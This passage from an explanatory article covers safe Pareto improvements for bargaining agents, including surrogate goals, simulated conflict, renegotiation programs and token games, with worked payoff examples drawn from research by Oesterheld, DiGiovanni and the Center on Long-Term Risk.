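and at least one agent does strictly better in some case. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea for players who send representatives to play a game for them. By giving the representatives different goals, the players can sometimes guarantee themselves a better result without predicting how the representatives will play.

One example is a surrogate goal, a harmless thing that an agent learns to care about so that others will threaten that instead. Suppose the Target's developer uses one of Clifton's examples, a simulation of clouds, and makes the Target dislike it as much as the harm originally threatened. The Target will then pay 1 to prevent the simulation whenever it would have paid 1 to prevent the real harm. Its credence that the Threatener is bound and its critical risk of 0.1 stay the same.

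The Threatener needs a small reason to switch to the new threat, so suppose it would lose 1.9 by running the simulation, slightly less than the 2 it would lose by carrying out the original threat. The table gives the Target's payoffs according to its original goal, the one its developer cares about.

| | Original threat | Threat to run the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **The Target gives in** | Target −1, Threatener 1 | Target −1, Threatener 1 |
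| **The Target refuses and the Threatener executes the threat** | Target −10, Threatener −2 | Target 0, Threatener −1.9 |

Suppose, as before, that the Threatener thinks the Target's credence is 0.3 when it is 0.05. The Threatener still commits, the Target still refuses, and the Threatener still carries out its threat, but this only means that a computer simulates some clouds. In the earlier case, the Targets refused twenty of a hundred threats and lost 280 in total. With surrogate goals, they would lose only the 80 they paid, and the Threatener would gain 42 instead of 40.

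With a surrogate goal, the agents do not have to agree about how many Threateners are bound, or even know that they disagree. For any pair of credences, they make the same decision as they would without the surrogate goal, and only the result of carrying out a threat changes. They also do not need to agree on a fair payment, because the surrogate goal does not change the demand. By contrast, an agreed rule for setting credences can determine whether the Target has to pay.

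According to a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, this works only if the Target is just as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible original threat that would take very slightly more of the Threatener's resources. If the Target ignored surrogate threats, the Threatener would go back to threatening real harm. If the Target gave in just as readily to surrogate threats that took almost no resources, Threateners would have less to lose and would make more threats.

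Even the small discount lowers the chance of payment that the Threatener must expect before it commits, from 66.7% to 65.5%. A few Targets will therefore receive threats they would otherwise have escaped, which is why the Center on Long-Term Risk calls this an approximate safe Pareto improvement.

### Simulated conflict

Agents can also bargain as they otherwise would and, if they fail to agree, accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The two countries cannot agree on a division of territory because country 1 expects to win a war with probability 0.7, country 2 expects to win with probability 0.6, and fighting would lower each country's payoff by only 0.1. If a simulation that avoids this loss decides who gets the territory, country 1 expects a payoff of 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 2 expects 0.6 instead of 0.5.

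A lottery would not work here. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes one that awards a territory to each side with the probability that it would have won the war, but these countries disagree about that probability. Country 1 would insist on at least a 60% chance and country 2 on at least 50%, which add up to more than 100%. A simulation does not require them to agree on the probability, so each can go on believing that it will probably win.

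They do have to agree that the simulation is a fair substitute for war. If country 1 is confident because of its soldiers' courage, it may reject any simulator that ignores courage, and the two countries would then have their original disagreement over how the software should work. The loser must also be bound to hand over the territory, since it could still fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent, though it says there are important differences.

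### Why an agent might refuse to take part

An agent may worry about what its willingness to adopt a safe Pareto improvement will reveal, even though all the agents are better off if they all adopt it. Suppose the Threatener thinks there is a 60% chance that the Target would pay, which is too low for it to commit. It then learns that the Target has adopted a surrogate goal, decides that only nervous Targets would do this, raises its estimate to 80%, and commits. A Target with a credence of 0.3 loses 1, but the Threatener would have left it alone if it hadn't adopted the surrogate goal.

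DiGiovanni and colleagues examined when agents would choose to renegotiate given their own beliefs, without assuming that those beliefs are accurate or come from a common prior. In their model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary strategy, which it uses against any program that does not renegotiate. Against another renegotiation program, it works out what would happen if both used their ordinary strategies. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they use their ordinary strategies.

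A player provably never expects to do worse by turning its program into one that renegotiates, as long as the player is certain that others will not punish it for doing so. This means that if the two programs fail to renegotiate, the other program must treat the new one exactly as it would have treated the ordinary strategy inside it. The Threatener that took the surrogate goal as a sign of nervousness breaks this condition.

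The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a good argument for the assumption. Suppose agent A offers B a better outcome after a failed negotiation only if B has not bargained harder because A is willing to renegotiate. B would lose the offer by bargaining harder, so A has no reason to expect B to do so. However, B may be unable or unwilling to use such detailed information about A. If B only considers whether A renegotiates at all, and bargains harder with agents that do, A may have been right to worry.

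Oesterheld has also pointed out that even if a surrogate goal makes the Target better off than its original strategy did, some third strategy might be better still. For example, a Target that could publicly commit to refusing every threat might prefer that to paying 1 to protect some clouds.

### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

A less destructive substitute for war could lead states to try to take more, just as insurance can make people careless. In the earlier example based on Fearon's model, state A would win a war half the time at a cost of 0.1, while B's cost could be anything from 0 to 0.4. A did best by taking 0.65 of the territory and accepting a 37.5% risk of war.

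Suppose a harmless simulation would replace the war, and B gives in exactly when it would have done before. A has less to fear from a refusal, so it does best by demanding 0.7 of the territory, and the chance of a refusal rises to 50%. If war would have done B 0.3 of harm, B gives in either way but keeps only 0.3 of the territory instead of 0.35, so it would rather not take part. B is also tempted to refuse more often, because once refusing is harmless, it would rather have an even chance in the simulation than accept 0.35.

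B can protect itself by staying out unless A's demand is the same as it would have been without B's participation. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this condition participation independence. If A demands 0.65 in both cases, B still keeps 0.35 when it gives in, and when it refuses, it no longer suffers the losses of war. A's expected utility rises from about 0.56 to 0.59.

A would get slightly more by cheating, about 0.60, so B has to verify what A would have demanded if B had stayed out. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, B can do this easily because its program can read the ordinary strategy inside A's program. Verifying what a government or a large neural network would have demanded is much harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to know whether a surrogate goal could avoid this problem. If a developer handed all the bargaining to an agent with such a goal, others might need to verify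 only that the developer had changed the agent's goal.

Some researchers think participation independence is too weak. Suppose A expects B to take part, so it settles on a demand of 0.7 and makes that demand whatever B does. This satisfies participation independence, but if B stays out, the two states face a 50% risk of a real war instead of 37.5%. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires A to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that B would stay out, which is 0.65 in this example. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not settled which condition agents would insist on.

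The stricter condition would also affect timing. An agent that cares about the clouds has a reason not to provoke threats against them, so its developer should probably give it the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. A developer that makes those commitments first will know that nobody is going to threaten anything it values, so it will have less reason to avoid provoking threats.

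### Choosing between improvements

Agents may want different safe Pareto improvements, just as they wanted different bargains. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot gives their owners payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 3, and the third gives them 1 each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, both owners get 0. Each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, expecting the other to yield, so they fail to agree. Both owners would gain from a rule that scheduled a meeting anyway, but one would like the rule to pick the first slot and the other the second.

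In DiGiovanni and colleagues' partial solution, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept, and both take one of the best outcomes that appear in both sets. An assistant can safely add the third slot to its set. That slot gives the other owner only 1, the same as if they had yielded completely, so the offer does not reward stubbornness. Under assumptions about beliefs like the earlier one, each player is willing to add such outcomes. Each then gets at least the lowest payoff it would receive in any efficient outcome.

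The same reasoning applies to a Threatener whose program punishes every refusal and a Target whose program always refuses. The efficient outcomes are payment and no threat, so the guarantee is −1 for the Target and 0 for the Threatener. They could reach it if the Target gave 1 to a charity that neither of them cares about. The Target would save nothing by refusing and the Threatener would gain nothing by threatening, but they would avoid losses of 10 and 2 respectively.

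DiGiovanni and colleagues also showed that agents cannot always be sure of getting more than this minimum. They proved their results for players who know each other's payoffs, commit simultaneously and can read each other's programs exactly. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds when one agent commits first, but it has not finished checking this. It has also found that the published algorithm offers its fallback even to an agent that renegotiates more aggressively, which gives other agents a reason to exploit it. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this.

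### Improvements that people could check

Agents that cannot read each other's programs may still be able to keep promises that others can check afterwards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, propose that players first play a "token game" by writing their moves on pieces of paper. Before the token game, the players commit to what they will really do after each of its possible results.

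*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. In one example, the players are in a game of Chicken, but the second can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never concede without an agreement, since swerving is always better for them. But conceding gives the largest total payoff, so the players can agree to it and share the gains.

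| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only the first dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only the second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3. If both write "dare", they use a random draw that sometimes makes them actually crash, so that each gets −2 on average.

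No single deal would satisfy two players who are each sure that the other will swerve, because each expects 5 and there is only 8 to share. They can still agree to the token game, because no result in it is worse for either of them than the same result in the original game. The token game replaces every original payoff $v$ with $0.5v + 2.5$, which does not change how a player who maximizes expected utility compares risks. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that players will make the same choices as before. People might choose differently if a loss of 2 frightens them less than a loss of 9.

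Another of their schemes brings in an outsider who is willing to bet. In a version of Chicken without the option to concede, the payoffs add up to −18 if both players dare and 6 otherwise. The players commit never to crash in reality, and before playing the token game they sell a security that pays 24 if both dare in it. If both do dare, they choose a safe outcome in reality and pay the 24 this saves to the security's holder, which leaves each of them with the usual −9. A buyer who thinks each player will dare one time in six would pay up to 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67, which the players split. Only the buyer needs a belief about how they will play. But each player still loses almost 9 if both dare, so the scheme does little to protect them from the worst result.

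Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of safe Pareto improvement on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced improvements much more often than earlier methods, but they also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on an improvement, because payments could shift the gains from one player to the other.
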